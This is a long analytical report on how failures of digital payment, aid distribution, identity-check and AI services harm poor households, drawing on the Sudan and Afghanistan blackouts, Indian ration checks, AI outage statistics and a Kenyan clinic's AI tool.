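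Governments are encouraging the move from cash to digital payments. From January 2027, Uganda will limit cash withdrawals over bank counters to 50 million shillings a day (about $13,700) for individuals and 500 million for businesses, according to TechCabal's *Uganda's central bank caps cash withdrawals in digital payments push* (2026). Few households will reach their limit, but businesses may. If wholesalers and employers handle less cash as a result, less of it will reach the shops and agents that poor households turn to when mobile money stops working.

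## What happens to aid deliveries and welfare payments

Households that live on aid or welfare usually can't switch to another supplier if their food or money doesn't arrive. When computers or networks fail, staff can often use paper lists to check who should get help, but they still need food or money to give out.

### How aid agencies use digital systems

When a family arrives at a refugee camp, staff first register its members. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, keeps most of its records in proGres, a central system that staff open in a web browser. UNHCR's *Planning and Preparing Registration and Identity Management Systems* describes a second program, RApp, for places with little or no internet connection. RApp collects names, photographs and biometric data, such as fingerprints, and sends them to proGres later. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, says its own platform,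 SCOPE, also supports offline registration.

At an aid distribution, staff check each person's identity. UNHCR's biometric system, BIMS, compares fingerprints and irises with stored records. According to Accenture (2016), which built the system, a local server searches the site's own records, then queues new registrations for the central database. An offline site can therefore recognise people it has already registered, but until it reconnects, it can't check whether a new arrival has registered in another country.

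Staff then hand out food or send money. UNHCR and WFP share the Global Distribution Tool, which records who has collected what food. The *UNHCR-WFP joint update on use of biometrics* (2020) reports that it was in use in 14 operations. SCOPE can send payment instructions to a bank or mobile money company, but the family gets no money until that company's system is working too.

| Step | Digital systems | If the internet fails | Fallback |
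|---|---|---|---|
| Registering people | proGres, RApp, SCOPE | RApp and SCOPE store data and send it later | Paper forms, numbered slips |
| Checking identity | BIMS, IrisGuard, SCOPE | BIMS uses local records; IrisGuard probably needs a connection | Printed lists, ration cards |
| Handing out food | Global Distribution Tool, SCOPE | Can continue if staff have the list and local records | Punched cards, tally sheets |
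| Sending cash | SCOPE and a payment company | Usually stops | Banknotes, if the agency has enough |
| Tracking stock and reporting | SCOPE, Global Distribution Tool | Central records fall behind | Tally sheets, reports by radio |

The paper methods are slow but simple. CARE's *Note on ration cards*, from the aid charity's emergency handbook, describes cards with numbers around the edge. Staff punch one number at each distribution, so nobody can use the card twice for the same ration. People without cards can get numbered slips that match the numbers on the tally sheets. A list of recipients printed before the failure is also useful.

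Offline programs also have limits. WFP's *Introduction* to the SCOPE manual warns that central updates can make older versions of the app incompatible, so an office that has been offline for weeks may have trouble sending in its records. The manual also calls for an unshared 20-megabit connection, which a crowded satellite link is unlikely to provide.

IrisGuard, the iris-scanning system UNHCR uses in Jordan and nearby countries, makes recipients more dependent on a connection. In Jordan, refugees can buy food in camp supermarkets and withdraw money from Cairo Amman Bank's machines with an iris scan instead of a card or PIN. If the scanner can't reach the service that confirms their identity, they may have no other way to pay or withdraw money.

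Agencies have also moved their records into central systems. The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, reports that an earlier version of proGres consisted of separate offline databases. In 2019, UNHCR launched a central, cloud-based version in Kenya that lets governments and other agencies use the same records. This makes it harder for people to register twice, but one fault can now affect offices in many countries. WFP also describes SCOPE as cloud-based. Neither WFP's manual nor UNHCR's guidance names the company that hosts these systems, so outsiders can't easily judge whether a fault at AWS or Microsoft would stop them.

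Nobody seems to have documented a commercial cloud outage that stopped an aid distribution. This may be because aid systems' offline modes work, or because agencies don't report handing out food a day late. The best evidence on failed aid deliveries comes from two national blackouts, in which people also lost phone service.

### Sudan's blackout of February 2024

Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. Reuters' *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (2024) cites four industry sources who said the RSF began shutting down phone and internet networks on 5 February and finished two days later. The RSF controlled the phone companies' headquarters in Khartoum. The sources also said its soldiers had threatened a blackout unless engineers restored service in Darfur, a western region that had had none for months.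 An RSF source denied responsibility.

Estimates of the blackout's length differ. Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *ETC Situation Report #16* (2024) says the total blackout began on 3 February and two of the three mobile operators partially returned from 2 March, about four weeks later. (The cluster is a group of agencies, led by WFP in Sudan, that provides shared communications for aid workers.) Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sudan* puts the nationwide blackout at nearly 10 days, followed by weeks of disruption. Both may be roughly right, since some towns were reconnected earlier than others. The third operator, MTN, was still down at the end of March, and Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *ETC Sudan SitRep* (2024) says much of the country was still affected in May.

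The war had already damaged the banks, and many people paid for food through Bankak, the Bank of Khartoum's phone app. In Reuters' *Sudanese seek connections through Starlink after weeks of blackouts* (2024), a resident of Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum, says that there was no cash in the country and that people couldn't log in to Bankak. Cash was therefore already unavailable when the app failed, so people couldn't use it instead.

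Volunteers ran community kitchens for people with no other food and received donations for them through a banking app. *Millions of Sudanese go hungry as war disrupts food supply* (Eltahir, 2024) reports that the blackout had forced 221 kitchens in Khartoum state to close by early March. ReliefWeb, a UN site that collects humanitarian reports, puts the total number of kitchens at about 300, so nearly three-quarters had closed.

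The kitchens had little food in stock. A volunteer from Khartoum North told Reuters that the kitchens there had been about to restock when the networks went down and had enough for a week or 10 days at most. If the blackout lasted four weeks, they had nothing to cook for almost three of them. Another volunteer said no trader would give them food without payment.

Some volunteers travelled to Shendi, which ReliefWeb places 80 km north of Khartoum, where the internet was working again and they could receive donations. The banking apps must therefore have been running, but Khartoum lacked a connection to them. Others used Starlink, a satellite internet service that Sudan didn't normally authorise, and donations began to trickle in again. An hour of access cost about $2.50, and crowds overloaded the connections. A kitchen can spread that cost over hundreds of meals, so Starlink was probably a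 better substitute for kitchens than for individual families.

Sudan Tribune's *Internet outage halts food aid, leading to deaths in Khartoum* (2024) reports that a volunteer group linked civilian deaths to kitchen closures during the internet blackout. The blackout's role in these deaths is hard to separate from the war's. In Al Fiteihab, a besieged district of Omdurman, kitchens had already cut back meals in July 2023 because supplies couldn't get in.

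### Afghanistan's 48 hours without phones

The Taliban authorities shut down Afghanistan's fibre-optic network from 5 pm on 29 September 2025 until about 5 pm on 1 October. During those 48 hours people had no internet, mobile calls or text messages. The authorities gave no official reason, although a Taliban spokesman had said that a regional cut two weeks earlier was meant to "prevent vice".

UNAMA's *Out of reach* (2025), a briefing paper by the UN mission in Afghanistan, draws on interviews with 111 people in 32 of the 34 provinces. They aren't a representative sample, so their accounts can't show how common each kind of harm was. Without internet, cash machines stopped working, nearly all banks closed, and money exchangers shut. It was the end of the month, and some salaries arrived late. Families with cash rushed to buy rice, flour and oil, and some shopkeepers stopped selling on credit.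 AFP's *UN calls on Taliban to restore internet* (2025) reports that all flights from Kabul were cancelled on 30 September.

Health workers told UNAMA about several deaths that they blamed on the shutdown:

- In Laghman, a district hospital had run out of antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and its ambulance had broken down. A pregnant woman with severe bleeding waited hours while someone travelled to the provincial centre for help. Her baby died.
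- In Badghis, five malnourished children died on the first night. A doctor said the hospital was short of staff and couldn't call more doctors in.
- In Zabul, three children died because the hospital couldn't reach their relatives to ask them to bring blood from the blood bank.

Some of these children might have died anyway. In all three cases the hospital mainly needed a working telephone, which it would still have had during a cloud outage abroad.

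Women often had to wait longer than men. Taliban rules require a woman to have a male guardian for longer journeys and, in some areas, for any trip to a clinic. One family couldn't take a seriously ill pregnant woman to hospital promptly because no man was at home and they couldn't phone one. A hospital also couldn't discharge women and children who had arrived alone because it couldn't ask their relatives to collect them.

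Aid agencies were dealing with an earthquake and a large number of people returning from Pakistan, many of them against their will. At the border, biometric registration failed, and staff registered people by hand. But the agencies soon ran out of banknotes, and they couldn't get more from the banks or send money electronically. Camps became overcrowded as people waited. The failure lasted two days, but some people had already arranged transport to their home provinces and left without the money, which they may never have received.

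A reserve of banknotes at the border could have prevented much of this, though it would have attracted thieves. Food already in a camp is easier to protect from a digital failure, because staff can hand it out using a paper list.

The earthquake response also lost its communications. When heavy rain flooded survivors' tents, staff couldn't reach headquarters to ask for help, and the families had nowhere to sleep for two days. Another aid worker couldn't use email, WhatsApp or Microsoft Teams, which delayed urgent referrals. A failure at Microsoft or WhatsApp could interrupt this kind of work even where the country's own networks were working, though staff could still phone each other.

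### Identity checks at Indian ration shops

India distributes subsidised grain through local ration shops, many of which check customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar, the national identity system. If the check fails, a shopkeeper may have to send people away even when the shop has grain.

In November 2023 a power cut at a state data centre in Kerala disrupted the server that handles these checks, and rations stopped across the state, according to Kerala Kaumudi (2023). A cloud outage might have a similar effect, although this data centre belonged to the state and not to a foreign company. New software can also disrupt rations. In October 2025 the Government of Goa told residents that installing a new system had disrupted grain distribution (*Delay in Distribution of Ration*, 2025).

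During another failure in Goa, shops switched from fingerprints to iris scans and one-time codes. The Goan's *Tech glitch hits ration supply* describes long queues and repeated visits because the shops had limited equipment for these methods. The state extended the deadline for collecting April's grain to the 26th, but a family that has run out of grain must still buy or borrow some while it waits.

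Identity checks can also exclude people when all the computers are working. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied this in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. The state introduced fingerprint checks across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million recipients, and the researchers chose at random which sub-districts got them first, so later differences in what households received were probably due to the checks.

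The checks alone didn't measurably reduce theft of grain or change the average household's ration, but they raised the cost of collecting it, counting both time and money, by about 17%. For the roughly 23% of recipients who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand, the value of rations fell by about 10%. That lowers the average across all recipients by only about 2.3%, so the loss is largely hidden in the average.

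The state later used the shops' electronic records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and reduced new deliveries accordingly. Theft fell sharply, but legitimate recipients also got less, presumably because some shops no longer had the grain that their records showed. This part of the study was not randomized, so its results are less certain. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5–2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point during the reforms.

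That number can't be used to predict the harm from an outage, because an outage stops everyone who uses the system and ends when engineers fix it, whereas the reforms hurt particular people, sometimes for months. The study can still help officials decide what shops should do in an outage. Fear of theft may make officials hesitate to let shops accept paper cards. But if fingerprint checks alone did little to reduce theft in Jharkhand, suspending them for a day or two would probably not increase it much.

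India has since added face recognition to a separate food programme for young children, pregnant women and new mothers. *AI facial recognition is denying food to pregnant women across India* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that centres have turned women away because the software didn't recognise their changing faces. The government's figures don't show how often this happens. By December 2025, 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible children had received rations under the new system (Deccan Herald, *2.79 crore Anganwadi kids avail benefits of take home ration scheme*). The rest may include children whose centres had not started using it.

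### Stocks and delivery times

A clinic or camp runs out of supplies if its stock doesn't last until the next delivery:

Days without supplies = normal delivery time + delay − (stock when ordering ÷ daily use)

Stock lasts if it covers the delivery time plus any delay. For example, a hypothetical clinic uses 10 cartons of therapeutic food a day for malnourished children and orders more when it has 400 left, enough for 40 days. Delivery takes 30 days, so the clinic has 10 days to spare, and a database failure that delays the order by two days does no harm. If a war adds 25 days to the journey, the clinic goes without food for 15 days.

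If a budget cut forces the clinic to wait until it has only 300 cartons left before it orders, it has no spare stock to cover a delay. The two-day database failure then leaves it without food for two days, and the war leaves it without food for 25 days. A computer fault that would otherwise be harmless can therefore become dangerous when stocks are cut.

Agencies shorten delivery times by storing supplies near places that may need them. WFP manages a network of five depots for the UN and other aid organisations. The one in Dubai sent nearly 5,000 tonnes of aid, worth over $44 million, to 74 countries in 2025, according to Awad's *WFP-led hub keeps humanitarian aid moving amid Middle East crisis*. The World Health Organization (WHO) has its own hub in Dubai, which handled more than 500 emergency orders for 75 countries that year.

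A large aid depot serves many countries cheaply, but like a shared cloud region, it can fail all of them at once. In early March 2026, the war that damaged AWS's data centres in the UAE also halted work at WHO's emergency hub in Dubai for several days. Al-Monitor's *Middle East war halts work at WHO's Dubai emergency hub* (2026) reports that WHO couldn't access $18 million of health supplies there and that another $8 million of shipments couldn't reach the hub. The pause affected more than 50 requests from 25 countries, according to Arab News' *WHO says Dubai global emergency logistics hub ‘resuming operations’* (2026). Work resumed on 6 March.

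The shipping problems lasted longer. WFP's depot stayed open but filled up with cargo diverted because ships were avoiding the Strait of Hormuz, including 56 containers of fortified cereal for Afghanistan. In April, Doctors Without Borders had more than 100 tons of therapeutic food for Yemen stuck in a Dubai port. NPR's *Medical supplies are stuck in Dubai* (2026) quotes the charity's programme manager as saying its children's wards were already at 120% of capacity. Medicines for Sudan sat in Dubai for weeks before going by road to Oman and onward by air, according to the International Rescue Committee's *Air freight capacity on key routes is down up to 50%*.

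Stocks already inside the country don't depend on these routes, and OCHA (2026), the UN's aid coordination office, said in March that its teams had placed some there in advance. But local stocks can expire, fighters may loot them, and they may be in the wrong town. An agency with one central depot can send supplies wherever the next emergency happens, so it needs less stock overall.

### Emergency communications and aid cuts

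Radios and satellite equipment also work best when they are already in place. Sudan's government began approving imports of telecommunications equipment for aid agencies on 5 March 2024, a month after the blackout started. The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster brought in 250 handheld radios that day and stored them in Port Sudan for later use. Forty of the cluster's 41 internet sites were then in Port Sudan and Kassala, in the east, far from the closed kitchens in Khartoum.

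The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's network in Sudan has since grown to 67 sites. According to its *ETC Situation Report #36* (2026), the cluster entered 2026 without secured funding and advised its partners to prepare other connections in case the service closed. It needed $5.5 million for the year, or about $82,000 per site. In May, its *Sudan conflict* page still listed 0% of this as received.

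Aid workers lost another substitute at the same time. Sudan's regulator told WFP in January that it would end all Thuraya satellite phone services on 1 February because the company's licence had expired. Agencies had used these phones to track convoys and keep staff safe. ACAPS's *Analysis of humanitarian access in the Darfur and Kordofan regions* (2026) reports that without the phones, agencies can't coordinate movements and have less security monitoring, which delays aid. More money for the cluster would not have solved this, because satellite phones also need a government's permission.

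Other agencies are also short of money. The UN's humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher, called the funding shortfall the most severe in the history of humanitarian aid, according to DevelopmentAid's *Squeezed by aid cuts, UN agencies force a radical operational shift*. UN agencies plan to merge warehouses, vehicle fleets and back offices. *The Humanitarian Reset* (2025) proposed merging the telecommunications and logistics clusters, and by May 2026 the two were meeting together, according to ITU's *Opening Remarks, Logistics and Telecommunications Cluster Plenary Meeting* (2026).

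Merging could save money without reducing supplies, for example if two half-empty warehouses become one full one. But a fire or a blocked road would then cut off both agencies' stocks. It is unclear how much the cuts have reduced emergency stocks, because most of the public evidence is budgets and reorganisation plans rather than stock counts.

Digital cash can make recipients dependent on the emergency network too. In July 2025 the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster and WFP set up a small mobile network at a refugee site in Port Sudan so that 240 refugees could use digital cash transfers and banking services (*ETC Situation Report #31*, 2025). If the network closed for lack of funding, those refugees might have money in their accounts but no way to spend it at the site.

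## What is lost when an AI service stops

When an AI service stops, people can usually still do the tasks they used it for, but more slowly or less well. For example, a clinician who uses an AI model to check her diagnoses has to rely on her own judgement. Losing mobile money or an aid payment can be worse, because people may be unable to buy food. The harm from an AI outage depends on how often the service fails, who relies on it and how well they can work without it.

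### How often AI services fail

The most detailed study of this is *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, by Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025). They collected everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, a maker of role-playing chatbots, had published on their status pages up to 31 August 2024. The data cover eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, and the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, through which other firms' software sends requests to a model. A bank's or clinic's AI tool normally depends on an API, which can keep working when the chatbot fails.

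Most of the 542 incident reports include a timeline. Chu and colleagues measured how long each incident lasted, from the first notice until the company declared it resolved, and the time between the start of one incident and the start of the next. The table gives their results for five of the services.

| Service | Median duration | Mean duration | Median gap | Mean gap | Average availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
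| ChatGPT | 1.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 days | 4.0 days | 99.66% |
| Claude | 0.9 hours | 3.2 hours | 1.7 days | 4.8 days | 99.84% |
| OpenAI API | 1.2 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.0 days | 5.6 days | 99.82% |
| Anthropic API | 0.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.1 days | 5.2 days | 99.92% |
| Character.AI | 1.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 3.9 days | 8.7 days | 99.59% |

A few long incidents make the mean durations much longer than the medians. About 6% of OpenAI's incidents and 8% of Anthropic's lasted more than a day. Chu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT fails less often than Claude. This is true of the median time between incidents, but the mean time was longer for Claude.

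An incident every few days sounds alarming, but many incidents were minor. The companies distinguish major outages, which most users experience, from partial ones, which reach a smaller share. The availability figures give a partial outage less weight:

Time lost = major outage time + 0.3 × partial outage time

By this formula, ChatGPT lost about 46 hours in 19 months, based on roughly 28 hours of major outages and 58 hours of partial ones. Claude lost about 16 hours in 14 months, nearly all of it in partial outages. The companies reported all these incidents themselves, so the true totals may be higher.

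Incidents were most common between 8 am and 4 pm in California, and OpenAI and Anthropic had more of them on weekdays. In summer, those hours run from 6 pm to 2 am in Nairobi and from 8:30 pm to 4:30 am in Delhi, when most offices are closed. This probably spared African and Asian workers some of the disruption, but incidents can still happen during their working hours. Anthropic (2026) reported two successive faults on Friday 13 November 2026 that together lasted most of the afternoon in Nairobi. Another began at 10:32 am Nairobi time the following Monday and lasted over an hour.

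Availability has changed since Chu and colleagues collected their data. The next table converts more recent status-page figures into hours lost per 90 days. The figures for the first two periods come from OpenAI (2026), Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) and Anthropic's status page, and those for September come from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

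| 90-day period | ChatGPT | OpenAI APIs | Claude chatbot | Claude API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | 1.9 hours | 0.2 hours | | |
| Spring 2026 | | | 25.5 hours | 17.9–20.5 hours |
| To 4 September 2026 | 7.8 hours | 1.3 hours | 13.0 hours | 10.8 hours |

Claude became less reliable than it had been in 2023–24, while OpenAI's API became more reliable. Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, calls the Claude API's availability in early 2026 substandard for business use. By September it had improved to 99.5%, still only matching the weaker local phone network in the earlier invented example. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) also shows incidents falling from 44 in July to nine in September.

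Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, instead counted reports from US users of its Downdetector website that a service wasn't working. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a day counts as "high-disruption" if a service gets more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

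This count probably exaggerates the decline in Claude's reliability. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* notes that Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which lowers its median. In March 2026 it averaged 2,830 reports a day, so if its median was below 283, even an average day that month would have counted as high-disruption. A service with more users also gets more complaints about the same fault. The other three services had 12 high-disruption days in early 2026, up from at most six a year earlier, so they seem to have had more disruption too. All the complaints came from the US, so the count can't show whether users in Lagos or Dhaka had the same experience.

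AI services fail for some of the same reasons as other cloud services. On 23 July 2026, routine network maintenance at a company that supplies OpenAI with computing removed routes that carried traffic in and out of a region. According to OpenAI, engineers had restored most of the connections when the supplier's automatic defences against attacks began to block legitimate traffic. The disruption to ChatGPT and the API lasted nearly seven hours.

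An AI service can also stop when nothing has broken, because the provider runs short of computing capacity. On 2 June 2026, Claude users could log in but got no answers. Anthropic blamed an unexpected lack of capacity, according to *Anthropic's Claude goes offline in major outage due to 'capacity constraints'* (Cabral, 2026). Large models need scarce and expensive chips, so a provider may have few spares when demand jumps.

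### The failures of 3 September 2026

A firm that arranges to switch AI providers during an outage can still lose service if several providers fail at once, as Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok did on 3 September 2026. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to fail together (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*).

Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, at about 13:25 UTC. Claude's outage lasted until 16:16 and Grok's over three and a half hours. ChatGPT followed at 14:43. OpenAI fixed the first fault by 15:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), but ChatGPT then had a second period of errors. Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. That period runs from the start of ChatGPT's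 first fault to the end of Claude's outage, so it may include some minutes when ChatGPT was working normally.

The Claude and Grok outages probably had the same cause. SpaceXAI said its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem but did not say where it was.

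The cause of ChatGPT's failure is less clear. OpenAI blamed a routing error. Some people on the social network X suggested that Claude and Grok users had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which is possible, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the others. Another theory was that a Microsoft cloud region in the eastern US had failed, but Notebookcheck found no such incident in Microsoft's public records the next day. None of the companies has linked its outage to another's.

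A second provider would have helped some users but not others. Google reported no outage of Gemini, though some of its users complained. A firm with Claude as its main model and Gemini as its backup would probably have kept working, while one with Claude and Grok would have lost both. Few customers could have known in advance which backup would keep working, because they can't easily find out which data centres a model runs in.

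Two providers that fail independently should rarely be down together. If Claude's chatbot is unavailable 0.6% of the time and ChatGPT 0.36%, both will be down at once for

0.006 × 0.0036 × 90 days ≈ 3 minutes

in an average quarter. At that rate, it would take about eight years to accumulate the 93 minutes of 3 September. Even if the true overlap was half as long, the calculation clearly leaves something out, such as a shared data centre or users who all switch to the same backup.

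Chu and colleagues found no correlation between providers' outages in the data up to August 2024, and they suggest using one provider to back up another. Their API figures support this, since OpenAI's API had an outage on only one of the 25 days when Anthropic's did. The chatbots look less independent. ChatGPT had an outage on seven of Claude's 29 outage days, when about three would be expected by chance. Both failed more on weekdays, which explains part of the difference, and two outages on the same day may have been hours apart. Anthropic has since started to rent computing from a competitor, so the 2024 data may understate the risk of providers failing together.

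The outages drew far more complaints from the US than from any poor country. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports over 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from the US and 2,800 from India. India has about four times as many people, but ChatGPT failed after 8 pm there, and Indians may be less used to reporting faults on an American website.

### Who relies on AI services

Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15–64 in 147 economies who have used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot. The worldwide share was 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (IT之家, 2026). The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) also gives the figures for the UAE and Thailand. IT-Online reports the South African figure, which is for the first quarter.

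| Economy | Share of people aged 15–64 who used AI |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Global North average | 28.8% |
| Japan | 24.7% |
| South Africa | 23.1% |
| Global South average | 16.2% |
| Thailand | 13.4% |

A country can depend heavily on one digital layer and lightly on another. Thailand, for example, is very exposed to a Cloudflare outage, but comparatively few Thais would notice if ChatGPT stopped.

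The Global South still has most of the world's AI users because it has most of the world's people. Averages of 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South produce a world average of 18.8% only if about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South, which would put roughly two-thirds of all AI users there. Many of them presumably live in large middle-income countries such as India and Brazil rather than in the poorest ones.

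Microsoft makes these estimates by adjusting anonymous usage data from its own products for the devices people have in each country and for use on phones (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Diffusion*). The adjustments matter most where few people own a Windows computer, so the estimates are probably least reliable for poor countries. Misra and colleagues also found that AI use rises strongly with a country's income. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply, poor connections and a lack of skills among the obstacles in poorer regions.

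Few people in most poor countries use AI, so an outage today can do only limited harm there. If one adult in ten uses AI, and many of them use it for homework or to polish an email, a two-hour outage will hardly affect the country's food supply or hospitals. This measure of use counts anyone who used AI during the period, so it is a poor guide to how many people couldn't do their jobs without it.

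But it also leaves out people who depend on AI through someone else. A mother who has never used a chatbot may take her child to a clinician who uses one. A few thousand clinicians with an AI tool could matter more to the poor than millions of casual users.

### A day without AI at a Kenyan clinic

In trials of AI tools, one group works with the tool and a control group works without it, as everyone would during an outage. The difference between the groups is a first estimate of the loss from an outage.

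Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. It worked with OpenAI to build AI Consult, which uses an OpenAI model to check a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. The clinician can ignore the warning. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics. In a sample of records reviewed by independent doctors, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

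Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda, and treatment errors in 29,000. Dividing by 365 gives the loss from a one-day outage:

- 22,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 60 more visits with a diagnostic error
- 29,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 79 more visits with a treatment error

These numbers can't be added together, because a clinician who gets the diagnosis wrong will often get the treatment wrong too.

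The same method can estimate the loss over a year. OpenAI's APIs were available 99.94% of the time in the summer of 2026. If API downtime at that rate were the only cause of outages, it would lead to about 13 extra visits with diagnostic errors a year, out of the 22,000 that the tool would otherwise prevent. If Penda's clinics had an internet connection that worked 99.5% of the time, connection failures would lead to about 110. The local network may therefore matter more to patients in Nairobi than the model provider's reliability.

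An error that a reviewer finds in a record may not hurt anyone. Many patients in primary care have coughs, stomach upsets and other illnesses that pass whatever the clinician prescribes. A randomized trial at Penda in 2026 found no measurable short-term difference in its primary patient outcome between patients whose clinicians had the tool and those whose clinicians didn't. On that evidence, a one-day outage would probably do no detectable harm to the average patient.

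Losing the tool could still harm some patients. Serious harm from a wrong diagnosis is uncommon, and detecting a small change in an uncommon outcome takes a very large trial. Suppose 4% of patients stay ill without the tool and 3.8% with it. A trial would need roughly 150,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of finding this difference. The tool would still spare one patient in 500, and a missed case of meningitis would be a disaster for the family.

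The figure of 60 visits is rough for other reasons too. AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write better notes, so some of the control group's "errors" may have been things clinicians did but didn't write down. Penda worked hard to get its staff to use the tool, and a clinic where clinicians ignore the warnings would lose less if the tool stopped. OpenAI and Penda both had an interest in a good result, although independent doctors judged the records.

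The control group also differs from clinicians in an outage because its members started each day knowing that they had no AI tool. In an outage, a clinician may wait for a warning that never comes, or assume that no warning means no problem. The second mistake is especially dangerous, and good software would prevent it by showing clearly that the check didn't run. A clinician who knows that the tool is down may take extra care, which would reduce the loss.

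### When people have got out of practice

The estimate assumes that clinicians who lose the tool are as good as those who never had it. If they have lost some of their skill through relying on it, an outage does more harm than estimated. For example, if radiologists spotted 80 of every 100 tumours on their own and 85 with AI in a trial, the estimated loss from an outage would be five per 100. But if they could spot only 75 unaided after some years with the tool, the loss would be ten.

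The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Doctors then used AI for some examinations and not for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (of 648).

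Six percentage points is a large drop, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study was observational, and critics point out that the centres also became much busier, carrying out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors could have missed more adenomas even if their skills hadn't changed. Three months also seems a short time for very experienced doctors to lose a skill.

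Another result from the study makes it less likely that lost skill explains the whole drop. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If only their unaided skill had declined, one would expect the AI-assisted rate to be at least as high as that earlier rate. It seems more likely that the patients, the workload or both had changed. Some loss of skill is still plausible, since people generally get worse at things they stop practising, but the Polish study is weak evidence of how large or fast the loss is.

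Clinicians can also learn from AI tools. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult triggered fewer of its most serious warnings as the study went on, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the mistakes behind them. They should keep some of that learning during an outage. A tool that comments on a clinician's own decision probably preserves more skill than one that makes the decision first, because the clinician still has to think the case through.

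The loss of staff may matter more than the loss of skill. In another invented example, a welfare office has 20 people who answer 1,000 calls a day. It introduces a chatbot that handles 800 calls and keeps only four staff. If the chatbot stops for a day, the four can answer 200 calls, and the other 800 callers get no help. A trial before the job cuts would not have revealed this, because its control group would have had all 20 people. It might have shown only that the chatbot made answers slightly faster.

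For this reason, the harm from AI outages can grow even if the outages become rarer. Trained staff can substitute for the AI tool, so an office that lets them go to save money has fewer people to do the work when the tool fails. An office in a rich country may be able to call in temporary workers, but a rural clinic has nobody to call in if it never had a doctor and uses AI to help a nurse do some of a doctor's work.

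### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Governments have also taken AI services away, which lets researchers see what people do without them. On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. Access returned on 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block to study programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared users in Italy with users in other European countries before and after the block began.

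Kreitmeir and Raschky studied over 8,000 professional programmers in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They found that Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT block and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose sharply, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The programmers may therefore have lost time mainly because they were trying to regain access.

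Their later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and found a more mixed effect. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Less experienced programmers wrote better code and, for a short time, more of it, perhaps because they were no longer spending time on poor suggestions from ChatGPT. Neither study found a lasting collapse in output.

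This is mildly reassuring but a poor guide to an outage in 2026. ChatGPT was four months old when the block began, so few people had changed how they worked and no firm had cut its staff because of it. The models were also much weaker. AI now writes a large part of the code at many software companies, and programmers who hand over whole tasks would lose more than those who used to ask a chatbot for an occasional snippet. Italians could also get around the block by making their connection appear to come from another country, which doesn't work when the provider's own computers are down.

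### When a government orders a model withdrawn

In June 2026, customers lost access to AI models because of a government order rather than a technical fault. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

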